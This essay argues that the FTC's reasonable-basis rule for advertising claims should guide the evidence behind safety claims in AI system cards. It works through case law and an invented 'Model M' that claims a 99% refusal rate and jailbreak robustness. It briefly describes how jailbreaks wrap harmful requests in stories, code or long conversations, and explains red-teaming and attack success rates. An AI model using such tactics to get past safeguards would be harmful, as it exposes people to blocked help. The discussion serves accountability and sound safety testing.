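# What evidence should count as substantiation for claims that an AI model is safe

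## The reasonable-basis rule and the documents it would apply to

United States consumer-protection law requires a company to have enough evidence to justify an objective claim about its product before making it. Lawyers call this evidence a reasonable basis, and the tests and studies that go into it substantiation. The rule developed around claims about products such as sunburn lotion, car tires and headache pills. AI developers now make objective claims too, such as that a model declines nearly all harmful requests or resists attempts to trick it. They publish many of these claims in model cards and system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. The advertising rule offers a tested way to ask what evidence a developer should have before publishing such a claim.

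### Section 5 and the test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers. Congress created it in 1914 to prevent "unfair methods of competition" and deliberately left the phrase undefined, reasoning that no list of unfair practices could be complete. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, recounts that the courts at first read this mandate narrowly. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled for the seller of an "anti-fat remedy" because the agency could not show harm to a competitor, regardless of the drug's effect on the people who took it. In response, Congress also outlawed "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938. That language, in Section 5 of the FTC Act, is the basis for nearly everything the agency does about advertising.

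The statute does not define deception either. The FTC (1983) defined it in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to Congress that drew a three-part test from decided cases. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

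Under the first part, the FTC does not need to find anyone who was actually misled, and a writer can also mislead by leaving out a qualification that readers needed. Under the second, the reasonable consumer depends on the audience. The FTC judges a prescription drug advertisement by how doctors would understand it, because the maker is addressing doctors. As for materiality, the FTC presumes it for any express claim and also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material. A company that expressly states a safety result will therefore find it hard to argue that the result made no difference to buyers.

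Two commissioners dissented from the 1983 letter, but the FTC applied the test in one of its own cases the next year. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted it with small reservations in *Federal Trade Commission v. Pantron I Corporation* (1994).

### From *Pfizer* to the 1984 policy statement

The reasonable-basis rule is older than the three-part test and comes from a case about Un-Burn, a sunburn remedy that Pfizer advertised on radio and television around 1970. In the television ad, a model said that it "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast." The FTC's staff charged that Pfizer had made these claims without well-controlled scientific studies to support them. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, Pfizer had tested the product's safety on animals and people, but before the campaign it had not tested on people whether the product relieved pain. Its evidence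 for pain relief was that it had injected the active ingredient into guinea pigs and that doctors had used the ingredients on sunburn for at least fifty years.

In July 1972, the commissioners dismissed the complaint, holding that Pfizer did not need well-controlled scientific tests to stay within the law. But their opinion also set a lasting rule that an advertiser who makes a positive claim without a reasonable basis violates Section 5 "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true."

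The FTC reasoned that a buyer who relies on an unsupported claim unknowingly takes a risk, and loses money if the claim is wrong. The maker can reduce that risk by testing the claim before making it, so the FTC put the cost of testing on the maker. It added that unsupported claims are unfair to competitors, who may lose customers because of them.

*Pfizer* made general a duty that earlier cases had imposed or suggested in narrower forms. In the first, a 1963 case about an inflatable swimming aid whose seller said it made the wearer "unsinkable," the FTC remarked that an advertiser probably has a duty to make reasonable inquiry before making any claim that could injure someone if it were false. In 1970 a federal appeals court enforced an order against a store that had advertised cheap eyeglasses and sold fewer than 10 pairs in 1,400 at the advertised price. The order required the store to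 run a statistically significant survey of its rivals' prices before it could call its own "discount" again.

The opinion shifted the burden of producing evidence to the advertiser, which must be able to show from its records what it knew when it made a claim. In court, the government still has to prove that the advertiser lacked a reasonable basis. Cas Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, later recalled that it shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases in "a major and lasting way," which is slightly imprecise.

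Critics thought the FTC had gone too far. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* objects that Congress, in 1938, had expected the legality of an advertisement to depend on whether it was true, and quotes one of the amendment's sponsors in support. A second complaint was that the rule is hard to obey, since an advertiser could weigh every relevant factor in good faith and the FTC could weigh the same factors and reach the opposite conclusion. The third objection was that the rule could come to require something close to conclusive proof. In early 1973, the FTC challenged the makers of the leading headache remedies on the theory that scientific tests of painkillers contradicted one another, so any unqualified claim of superiority was unfair. On that theory, disagreement among experts could be enough to defeat a claim. The third objection also applies to AI, where researchers still disagree about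 how to test a model.

The FTC (1984) reaffirmed the rule in a policy statement on advertising substantiation that still supplies the standard wording: firms must have a reasonable basis for objective claims, express or implied, before they disseminate them. *Pfizer* had rested the rule on unfairness, and the statement added deception as a second ground. The commissioners reasoned that anyone who makes an objective claim also implies that there is support for it, and that buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. A company that makes a claim without support therefore deceives its customers about the support, even if the claim is true. The amount of support required varies from claim to claim, depending partly on the harm a false claim would do.

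### False claims and unsubstantiated claims

The FTC can therefore challenge the same claim on two theories, which the Ninth Circuit set out in *Pantron*. The government must prove either that the advertisement's message is untrue (the falsity theory) or that the advertiser lacked adequate grounds for asserting it (the reasonable-basis theory). Under the reasonable-basis theory, the court first decides what level of substantiation the claim required, then whether the advertiser had it.

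*Pantron* shows how much harder it can be to prove a claim false than to prove that it lacked a reasonable basis. The company sold the Helsinki Formula, a shampoo and conditioner that supposedly stopped hair loss and regrew hair. The FTC had dropped its reasonable-basis theory, so it had to prove that the claim was false. At a five-day trial, it called three experts and introduced two studies, one of them randomized, double-blind and placebo-controlled. The judge found no scientifically valid evidence that the formula's key ingredient worked, but still ruled that the FTC had failed to prove the effectiveness claim false, because Pantron's own weak studies and satisfied customers suggested that the product worked for some people some of the time. The appeals court reversed that ruling on the ground that any benefit came from the placebo effect alone. If the FTC had kept its reasonable-basis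 theory, the finding that no valid evidence existed would have helped its case far more.

The FTC's *Zygon International complaint* challenged advertisers who had promised, among other things, that users would learn four languages and triple their reading speed within thirty days. One paragraph alleges that by making such promises the advertisers also represented that they "possessed and relied upon a reasonable basis" for them. The next alleges that they had no such basis, so this second representation was false. To prove that charge, the FTC does not have to establish how much customers' reading speed improved.

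The timing of evidence matters only when a company is charged with lacking substantiation. The company must have a reasonable basis for a claim when it makes the claim, but evidence about whether the claim is true is relevant whenever it was gathered. The FTC may still consider later evidence when deciding whether a complaint is worth bringing, whether gaps in the original evidence had any practical importance, and how broad an order to impose. It will not let a company use later evidence to make up for an inadequate basis, and a later test showing that the claim is true does not undo the violation.

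### Model cards, system cards and the language of testing

Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model, listing its intended uses and measured performance. Several leading developers now publish a longer document, the system card, when they release a model. It reports the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added, and it can run to hundreds of pages. Outside researchers, journalists and officials read these documents closely, and businesses that want to build on a model use them to compare products. Far more people see a single figure from a card, repeated in a news story or sales presentation, than open the card itself.

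Much of the safety testing in these documents begins with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, which lets a developer put the same questions to several models. In safety benchmarks, the items are often harmful requests, such as asking for help making a weapon, and the score is the refusal rate, the share of these requests the model declines. A grader decides whether each answer was safe. The grader may be a person, but it is often another AI model because there are thousands of answers to read.

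A plain request is the easiest case for a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model give help that its safeguards are meant to block. The attacker might wrap the request in a story, put it in code, or spread it over a long conversation in which no single message looks alarming. Developers look for these weaknesses by red-teaming, which means asking people or other models to try to break the safeguards. A good red-teamer changes tactics after each failure, which a fixed benchmark cannot do.

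The usual measure of jailbreaks is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. The two can differ widely. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and exactly one attempt succeeds on each request. The attack success rate is 5% by attempts (100 of 2,000) but 100% by requests, because the tester eventually got the blocked help every time. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one, without its unit, can misjudge how well the safeguards hold.

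Which figure matters depends on the attacker. Security engineers specify this in a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access, skill and time they have, how many tries they get, and what counts as success. A safeguard that stops a bored teenager with ten minutes may do little against a patient expert with a month.

### Model M

Model M is an invented general-purpose chat model. Its developer writes in the system card that the model "refuses 99% of harmful requests" and "is robust to jailbreaks." These two claims serve as the example for every step of substantiation.

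The first claim rests on one test, in which the developer put each of 50 harmful requests into 10 different wordings, making 500 prompts. Another AI model graded the answers and counted 495 refusals, or 99%. For the second claim, the developer ran a fixed set of jailbreaks that were already public, and nobody designed an attack specifically for Model M.

To show that the first claim is false, someone would have to test Model M independently and prove that it declines a smaller share of harmful requests than stated on the card. Someone challenging the claims for lack of substantiation would start from the developer's own file of 500 prompts, automated grades and a list of public attacks, and examine whether those materials justified the two sentences on the day the card came out. If the developer had published the card first and run the prompts a week later, it would have had no basis for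 the 99% at the time of publication, however well the model then did.

### An argument by analogy

The law may not apply to system cards. The policy statements of 1983 and 1984 deal with advertising and sales. The FTC's later enforcement statement on advertising (2016) covers only commercial speech that the agency has authority to regulate, and the agency weighs several factors to decide whether speech is commercial. A system card could be classified either way. A developer typically publishes it alongside a product it hopes to make money on, and customers use it to choose between products. But it reads like a technical report, and much of it is written for researchers and officials who are not potential customers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the agency has begun investigating these companies, but an investigation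 does not establish how the rule applies to a system card.

Applying the reasonable-basis rule to a system card is therefore an argument by analogy, and the analogy is strongest where the reasoning in *Pfizer* was strongest. A hospital considering Model M cannot easily run thousands of attacks on it first, but the developer can, and only the developer knows which tests it ran and which it skipped. If the claim is wrong, the hospital and its patients suffer much of the harm. In one respect the stakes are higher than they were with Pfizer's sunburn lotion, because a failed safeguard can injure people who never bought the product or read about it.

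The comparison is weaker on disclosure. Advertisers usually keep their evidence private, whereas a system card often includes much of the evidence alongside the claim, and a demanding standard might lead developers to publish less. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* predicted the same reaction among advertisers, who could avoid having to substantiate factual claims by removing them from their commercials and conveying a mood instead. Model M's developer could likewise delete the 99% figure and write that it takes safety seriously, which would leave the hospital with nothing to check.

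## Working out what a safety statement claims

The hospital considering Model M has been told only that the model "refuses 99% of harmful requests" and "is robust to jailbreaks." It cannot judge whether the developer had enough evidence for these claims until it knows what they mean. The FTC also starts its review of an advertisement by identifying the representations in it.

Four questions determine what the developer has to prove: whether it made the statement in commerce, whether the statement is objective rather than puffery (praise too vague to test), what it implies to the people who actually read it, and whether it would affect what they choose or do. If the developer did not make the statement in commerce, or the statement is puffery, the reasonable-basis rule does not apply and the last two questions do not arise.

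### Whether a system card is a commercial statement

A developer could argue that its system card is research and so falls outside advertising law. The tobacco company R. J. Reynolds made a similar argument in the 1980s about its advertisement "Of Cigarettes and Science," which explained how scientists test hypotheses and then discussed a large government-funded trial on heart disease. The FTC charged that the company had misrepresented the trial to make smoking look less dangerous. Reynolds answered that it was expressing an opinion on a public issue, and an administrative law judge at the agency dismissed the complaint.

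The commissioners reversed that decision in 1988, with their chairman dissenting. They agreed that the FTC has no jurisdiction over noncommercial speech, but held that a company can discuss science or a public controversy and still be speaking commercially. They relied on *Central Hudson* (1980), a Supreme Court case about New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. The majority there refused to give an advertisement full constitutional protection merely because it linked a product to a public debate, since companies can do that with almost any product. The commissioners sent the Reynolds case back for more evidence on whether Reynolds's advertisement was commercial. According to The Scientist's *FTC Action Requires Firms To Report Research Fairly In Ads*, Reynolds settled without admitting error and agreed not to misrepresent studies of smoking and health in future ads.

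The case is an imperfect match for a system card, because Reynolds published its piece as an advertisement. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a condom maker wanted to mail pamphlets to the public, and the Supreme Court relied on three features together: the company conceded that the pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. A system card also refers to a specific product, and the developer usually hopes to sell it, so the argument would be over whether the card is an advertisement.

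A technical format does not by itself win that argument for the developer. In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom, the video-meeting company, of overstating its encryption, and Nixon Peabody's *Federal Trade Commission settles data security complaint against Zoom* (2020) notes that Zoom had made some of the disputed claims in blogs and white papers. MedCity News reported that another appeared in a guide for health-care customers on complying with HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. Much like system cards, these documents had a specialist business audience. But Zoom settled, so no court decided whether they were commercial speech.

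*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a commentary from the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the FTC can hold AI developers to safety promises they make in a blog post or at a public event. The commitments it discusses, which seven companies announced at the White House in July 2023, included testing models for listed risks and publicly reporting the models' capabilities and limitations. The commentary concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases, the main precedents for this kind of enforcement, ended in settlements.

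Most system cards mix different kinds of statement. A developer that uses its card to argue about how governments should regulate AI is commenting on a public issue. When it writes that Model M refuses 99% of harmful requests, it is describing a product's performance, and there is a fairly strong case for calling that statement commercial. The case becomes much stronger once a salesperson copies the figure into a presentation for the hospital.

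### The First Amendment objection

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy that would treat a company as probably deceiving users if it steers its model's outputs away from what they reasonably expect. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that every model reflects subjective design choices, that the First Amendment protects both those choices and the outputs, and that the proposal discriminates by viewpoint. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that officials would have to make subjective judgments about matters such as "the best possible output." The International Center for Law & Economics complained that the FTC had largely avoided the question of when an AI provider's conduct is protected speech.

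These objections are much stronger against the proposal than against a rule about test results. An official needs a view of a political subject to decide whether a model's answer on it is distorted, whereas deciding whether Model M's developer had a basis for its 99% figure requires the prompts, the answers and the grades. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) points out that the FTC supports its proposal with earlier cases about misleading claims for the accuracy, efficacy or capabilities of AI products. Those cases are much closer to Model M's situation than the proposal is.

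The government can prohibit false or misleading commercial speech, but a developer might reasonably ask why it should be held responsible for an unsupported claim that turns out to be true. The FTC's answer is that making the claim also implies having evidence for it. That seems right for a percentage in a system card, which few people would take for a guess. It is less convincing for a tentative remark in a research discussion, where the writer may be inviting others to check it.

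### Whether developers would disclose less

Critics of *Pfizer* predicted that advertisers would replace factual claims with appeals to mood, and lawyers already give AI companies related advice. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) recommends plain, nontechnical language in public statements because a plaintiff will find it harder to measure against a legal or industry definition. It also tells companies to look out for words such as "all," "every" and "fully," and to document the factual basis for each claim before making it. The advice on documentation is close to the reasonable-basis rule itself, but the advice to use nontechnical language could produce a system card that nobody can test.

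In the Reynolds case, the FTC's general answer to worries about self-censorship was that commercial speech is hardier than other speech, so requiring accuracy is less likely to silence it. The usual explanation is that sellers can check facts about their own products and make money by publicizing them. This explanation works for a refusal rate that customers ask to see, but less well for an embarrassing finding that no customer knew to ask about, which a developer could leave out without losing business.

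Disclosure is also becoming less voluntary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a model. Pao and colleagues note that a system card can serve as that report. Developers covered by the act cannot limit their liability risk by publishing nothing, although they could still publish something vaguer. The requirement also complicates the question of whether these documents are commercial speech, because a document the state requires looks less like an advertisement.

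The developer could instead keep the number and narrow the claim. It could write that an automated grader counted 495 refusals in response to 500 prompts, which the developer had written from 50 harmful requests. That sentence gives more information than "refuses 99% of harmful requests" and requires less proof. A sensible standard would therefore require little evidence from a developer that accurately reports a test and much more from one that generalizes from it. Such a standard would probably still reduce disclosure somewhat, mainly the voluntary reporting of bad news.

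### Puffery and objective claims

The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. In *Pfizer*, it described puffery as hyperbole for which neither the agency nor the consumer "would expect documentation." A developer's statement that it cares deeply about safety fits that description.

The words around a vague phrase can change how people interpret it. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed, because the company had surrounded the phrase with grossly exaggerated claims, and "miracle" would lead buyers to believe those claims more readily. Similarly, "robust" might be loose praise on its own, but Model M's developer used it about a specific kind of attack, in a document full of test results.

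Adding "we believe" would not help the developer much. The FTC can challenge an opinion if the speaker does not honestly hold it, or if readers reasonably take it as a statement of fact. It generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact because people are entitled to rely on experts, and nobody knows more about Model M than its developer.

### Firestone's "Safe Tire"

From December 1967 to May 1968, Firestone advertised its product as "The Safe Tire." It promised buyers a safe tire "no matter how much or how little you pay." It also said that it personally inspected its tires, released none that failed, and tested new designs far beyond any driving condition a customer would meet.

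Firestone and the FTC agreed that the company had taken due care and had done its best to use the best manufacturing, testing and quality-control methods known to the industry. They also agreed that no method then known could ensure that every tire was free from defects.

The FTC concluded that the slogan was false as an unqualified promise, because some defective tires were bound to reach customers. It also found that the advertisement, by mentioning no limits, implied the tires were safe under all conditions of use. Firestone replied that it had promised only to do everything humanly and technically possible, and noted that a large majority of people in its own survey understood the slogan to mean less than absolute safety.

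The survey hurt Firestone more than it helped. Of a scientifically selected sample of tire buyers, 15.3% thought the advertisement meant that every Firestone tire was absolutely safe however people used it, or absolutely free from defects. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973), the Sixth Circuit acknowledged that the advertisement contained some puffing but upheld the FTC's finding, which it said would be hard to overturn if the advertisement had misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers.

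The FTC's order, which the court enforced, prohibited Firestone from implying that every buyer would get a defect-free tire and from misrepresenting its inspections. It banned "The Safe Tire" and similar phrases, and any suggestion that the tires were safe under all conditions. Firestone could still make other safety claims, but it had to state clearly, near those claims, that safety depends on conditions of use such as inflation pressure, vehicle weight and wear.

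The 15% figure is not a fixed threshold. The survey answer combined two beliefs, about defects and about use, so the figure does not show how many people held each. Since 1983 the FTC has asked whether a claim misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers," and the word "reasonable" excludes some misunderstandings. The agency's example is the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A buyer who read about Firestone's inspections and concluded that the tires had no defects made a much more reasonable inference.

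The agreed facts have a close parallel in AI, where no known method guarantees that a model will refuse every harmful request. Even a developer that has done its best cannot promise this. The 99% figure at least implies that the model sometimes fails. "Is robust to jailbreaks" is as unqualified as "The Safe Tire," and the equivalent of Firestone's disclosure would be a statement of which attacks the developer tried and under what conditions.

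That statement would have to be prominent. The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression and recognizes that many people read only the headline. Litton Industries, for example, advertised the results of a survey of independent service technicians but disclosed in fine print that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorized. The FTC held that the fine print did not correct the headline. A developer takes a similar risk if it puts 99% in the summary of its card and explains 200 pages later where the prompts came from.

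### Defined terms and *Shamoon v. GM*

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Investors later sued Cruise and its parent company, General Motors. In *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025), also known as *Shamoon v. GM*, a federal court in Michigan had to decide which of the companies' earlier statements about the cars could support a fraud claim.

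Executives had said the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term from the Society of Automotive Engineers' published scale. A Level 4 system must do all the driving within the conditions it is built for. When it cannot continue a trip, it must bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that remote staff had taken over some of the driving 2–4% of the time, and that cars often stalled in traffic until employees retrieved them. The court compared these allegations with the published definition and held that the investors had plausibly alleged that "Level 4" was false.

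Executives had also called the cars "fully driverless." The investors argued that this meant the cars needed no human input. But GM had consistently explained that it meant there was no safety driver in the vehicle, which was true, and Cruise had disclosed that it used remote operators, so the court dismissed most of this part of the case. One former chief executive had gone further and said the human was "out of the loop." The court accepted that this could be false, but dismissed the claim based on it because the investors had not adequately alleged that he knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

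Pao and colleagues conclude that a company turns possible puffery into a testable claim when it adopts a term from a recognized standard. The "Level 4" ruling supports them. But the court found that "fully driverless" also had a clear meaning and was not puffery, and that the investors had alleged nothing to show that the cars fell short of that meaning. A clear definition can therefore help protect a company from liability as well as expose it to liability.

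The ruling is a limited guide to AI claims. The court was deciding whether the case could continue, so it assumed the allegations were true. Securities fraud also requires intent or recklessness, which the FTC's three-part test for deception does not. The "Level 4" claims survived only against Cruise and two of its executives.

A third group of statements shows how the two bodies of law can differ in practice. GM's chief executive had said that the cars were safer than a human driver, and the court dismissed the investors' claim over this statement because they had given no figures for human drivers to compare with Cruise's. Under the reasonable-basis rule, the company would have needed that comparison before making the statement.

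AI developers have named levels of their own. In 2025, Anthropic's policy set out numbered AI Safety Levels, and OpenAI's framework defined "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer that says it is releasing a model under a certain level's protections is claiming that it has put those protections in place. If it says that a model falls below a threshold, it also implies that it ran tests that could have shown otherwise. Both claims are easier to check than a claim that a model is "safe," because they can be compared with a written definition.

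The comparison with Level 4 is inexact because an outside body wrote the driving scale, while AI developers write and revise their own scales. GM's success with "fully driverless" suggests that a court may accept a company's own definition if the company uses it consistently. A developer that weakened the requirements for a level but kept its name would be in a worse position, because readers who knew the old definition could easily be misled.

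A company can also make a testable claim with a term it never defined. The FTC alleged that Zoom did not provide end-to-end encryption as people typically understand it. In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), the judge let misrepresentation claims over a driver-assistance system proceed, partly because of the name "Autopilot."

### Who reads the statement, and what they do with it

A member of the public who sees the 99% from Model M's card in a news story will probably take it as a fact about the model in general. A security specialist will assume that it came from a particular set of prompts and look for the details. The hospital's purchasing manager may know what a benchmark is but not how much the result depends on its contents.

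If the developer had addressed the card to all three groups, the FTC would not let it choose the most expert of these readings. When reasonable people take more than one meaning from a statement and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one, even if the main message is accurate. Specialist publications can also influence people outside the specialty. The court in *In re General Motors* cited an earlier decision that technical information in medical journals could support a securities claim if stock analysts used the journals.

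Materiality should be easy to show for Model M's two sentences, since the FTC presumes it for safety claims. For implied claims about other matters, the FTC may want a consumer survey, credible testimony or evidence that the product costs more because of the feature. A March 2026 ruling suggests that courts may see technical information about AI models as useful to buyers. A federal judge in California refused to block a state law that requires developers to describe their training data, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality. Pao and colleagues caution that the ruling did not decide the merits and that xAI, which brought the challenge, was appealing.

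A claim can also be material because it affects what people do after they buy. The FTC brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing an oil filter, which affected how owners treated cars they already had. A hospital that believes Model M is robust to jailbreaks might decide not to add its own filter, and its patients would then depend entirely on the developer's safeguards.

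### Model M's two sentences

The table separates the claims a reasonable reader could find in Model M's two sentences. A full system card would need a much longer list; researchers extracted 56 claims from two published cards.

| Words in the card | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "refuses 99% of harmful requests" | 1. Model M declines 99 of every 100 harmful requests it receives. | Express |
| | 2. The developer measured this properly and has the results. | Implied |
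| | 3. The test requests resemble the ones real users send. | Implied |
| | 4. The test was large and varied enough to support a figure as exact as 99%. | Implied |
| | 5. When the model "refuses," the user gets none of the harmful help. | Implied |
| | 6. The model on sale behaves like the one the developer tested. | Implied |
| | 7. The most dangerous requests are not concentrated in the remaining 1%. | Implied |
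| "is robust to jailbreaks" | 8. Attempts to get around the safeguards generally fail. | Express |
| | 9. The developer tried a serious range of attacks and has the results. | Implied |
| | 10. The safeguards withstand attacks that someone designs for Model M. | Implied |
| | 11. They withstand a person who keeps trying. | Implied |
| | 12. They will withstand methods that attackers invent after the release. | Implied |
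| Both sentences together | 13. The model still refuses about 99% of harmful requests when users try to trick it. | Implied |
| | 14. A business can offer the model to the public without further safeguards. | Implied |

*Firestone* directly supports claim 2. The company had also advertised a tire that would "stop 25% quicker," and the Sixth Circuit thought it entirely reasonable to infer scientific testing from the percentage and the comparison. Claim 13 comes from reading the two sentences together. Listerine mouthwash labels printed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats, and the FTC found that the label implied the product could cure or prevent colds.

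Claims 12 and 14 are the most doubtful. Few specialists would expect any developer to vouch for a model's resistance to attacks that do not exist yet, and a careful hospital would probably not take two sentences as permission to drop its own precautions, but less expert buyers might do both. The developer could ask a sample of likely customers what they take the sentences to mean, as Firestone did with tire buyers, but it should ask before it publishes the card.

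## Deciding how much proof the claim needs

Once a developer knows which claims its system card makes, it has to work out how much evidence each one needs. Under the 1984 policy statement, a company that mentions its support, with words such as "tests prove," must have at least the support it mentions. If the company doesn't mention support, and there is no other evidence of what consumers would expect, the FTC weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of the proof, and how much proof experts in the field consider reasonable.

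The statement gives no formula for combining these factors. Suppose, for example, that Model M's card also claimed that the model "handles conversations about self-harm safely" and "resists misuse for weapons." Both claims concern serious dangers from the same chatbot, but they need quite different evidence.

### The six factors applied to two claims

The FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022) explains the factors. Under type of claim, it calls for more evidence when consumers would find the claim hard to check themselves. The hospital could partly check the self-harm claim by having its psychiatrists hold a few dozen conversations with Model M, but they would probably miss a failure that appears only after hours of conversation, or with one patient in a thousand. The weapons claim is harder to check because few hospitals employ anyone who could tell whether an answer about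 a pathogen would help an attacker, and testing the claim would mean asking for dangerous instructions.

Products related to health or safety generally need a relatively high level of proof. For the self-harm claim, the level needed depends largely on who uses the product. A hospital that offers Model M to psychiatric patients needs more assurance than a company that uses it to write software. For the weapons claim, it depends more on how capable the model is. If a model could not help with a weapon even with its safeguards turned off, the developer can support its claim by showing this. The developer of a highly capable model has to show that the safeguards work.

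The consequences of a false claim also depend on the type of harm. Suppose people have 10,000 conversations a week with Model M about self-harm. If the model handles 99% of them safely, it still fails 100 times a week, and any of those failures could contribute to a death. A successful request for help with a weapon would be far rarer, but a single one could contribute to a great many deaths.

However, the factor concerns the harm from a false claim, which can differ from the harm from a failed safeguard. The staff's example is someone who forgoes a more effective treatment because of an unsupported health claim. A false self-harm claim could do similar damage if the hospital believed it and did not give patients a crisis line number. A false claim about weapons would lead to harm less directly, because an attacker does not rely on the developer's claim. It would matter mainly if officials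 or business customers trusted it and did not take precautions of their own.

The FTC often considers both the benefits of a true claim and the cost of proving it, so that expensive testing does not keep valuable information from consumers. A true self-harm claim would directly help the hospital choose a product, and testing it is fairly affordable. Clinicians can write realistic conversations and grade the replies without putting a patient at risk. Proving that patients are better off after using the model would probably take a clinical trial, but the developer can avoid that expense by limiting its claim to the replies.

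A true weapons claim is useful mostly to officials and the public. Testing it takes scarce specialists and secure facilities, and the most direct experiment, seeing whether volunteers could build a weapon with the model's help, would be unethical. These difficulties justify accepting indirect evidence, such as specialists' judgments of how useful the answers would be, but they don't justify accepting weak evidence. Under the staff guidance, a company can't make any claim it likes just because the research is expensive.

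In judging what experts consider reasonable, the FTC gives great weight to the accepted norms of the relevant field. Suicide-prevention specialists have long experience judging what to say to a person at risk, but much less experience judging a chatbot's replies. The weapons claim requires expertise both in the weapons and in attacking AI models, and experts from the two fields may disagree about what makes a test adequate.

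These considerations suggest that the self-harm claim mainly needs broad testing, with many realistic conversations, including long ones, and clinicians checking the replies. The weapons claim needs deep testing, in which skilled people keep trying to defeat the safeguards and specialists assess whatever they obtain. A refusal test like the one behind Model M's 99% result would provide little support for either claim. A model that refused to talk to a suicidal person could score 100% and still be unsafe, and the number of plain requests a model refuses is weak evidence that its safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

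### When a claim mentions its own support

The FTC does not usually apply the six factors when an advertiser suggests that science has established its claim. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, Judge Srinivasan (2015) distinguished efficacy claims, in which an advertiser says only that a product works, from establishment claims, in which the advertiser suggests there is scientific proof of this. An establishment claim can describe particular evidence or refer to proof in general. The table applies these distinctions to Model M.

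| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Model M is robust to jailbreaks." | A reasonable basis under the six factors |
| Establishment, naming the evidence | "Three outside teams attacked Model M for a month, and none succeeded." | The evidence it names |
| Establishment, in general terms | "Testing proves that Model M is robust to jailbreaks." | Enough to satisfy the relevant scientific community |

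"Refuses 99% of harmful requests" is arguably an establishment claim, even though it doesn't mention a test. Readers would assume that the figure came from measurement, especially since it appears in a document full of test results. The Sixth Circuit thought tire buyers would make the same assumption about Firestone's claim that its tire stopped "25% quicker."

The developer could answer that the FTC does not treat every reference to a test as an establishment claim. In the *POM* case, the agency and the court distinguished advertisements that use studies as convincing proof from those that describe research in enough detail for consumers to judge it. The developer would have a good argument for putting a passage that explains where the 500 prompts came from and how often the grader makes mistakes in the second group, but not for putting a bare "99%" in the card's summary or a sales presentation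 there.

Whether a claim is classified as an efficacy claim or a general establishment claim may not matter much in practice. In *POM*, the FTC concluded that the company needed at least one randomized controlled trial (a study that assigns people by chance to a treatment or comparison group) for both.

Descriptions of effort can also imply proof. The staff guidance discusses a sports drink with a "clinically tested ingredient," a phrase that implies the ingredient passed the tests. POM advertised that $34 million in medical research backed its product, and the FTC found that mentioning large sums made the claimed benefits seem established. If a developer writes that experts spent thousands of hours red-teaming its model, it should expect readers to infer that the model did well.

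### Competent and reliable evidence

For health and safety claims, the FTC usually defines a reasonable basis as "competent and reliable scientific evidence." Under the traditional definition, the evidence must draw on professional expertise in the relevant area, and qualified people must have gathered and evaluated it objectively, using procedures that the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable (Shaheen, Mudge and Russell, 2010, *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation?*).

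The FTC has developed this standard most fully for health products, where it has settled or decided more than 200 cases since 1998. The 2022 guidance draws on those cases but does not have the force of law. It advises researchers to compare people who receive a treatment with a control group, because patients may improve for other reasons. An AI developer can make a similar comparison by trying the same attacks with the model's safeguards turned off. If the attacks fail just as often without the safeguards, the test does not show whether the safeguards work.

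Under the guidance, researchers should also settle their questions, methods and measures of success in advance, and report every outcome. In one example, a company tests a brain-stimulation device on people with depression and finds an improvement on only one of eight measures. It cannot advertise that result as proof, because the more measures a company tries, the more likely one will look good by chance. A developer that runs eight sets of jailbreaks and publishes only the best result has a similar problem.

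A well-run study can still fail to support the claim. In another example, a company advertises that its software improves memory and shows a man trying to remember where he left his keys. Its study measured only working memory, which people use to manipulate numbers in their heads, and losing keys is a different kind of memory failure. In a third example, an energy drink maker has good studies showing that each of two stimulants is safe on its own, but the combination may affect the body differently. Similarly, Model M's results in English might not hold in other languages, and separate tests of a model and its content filter might not show how well they work together.

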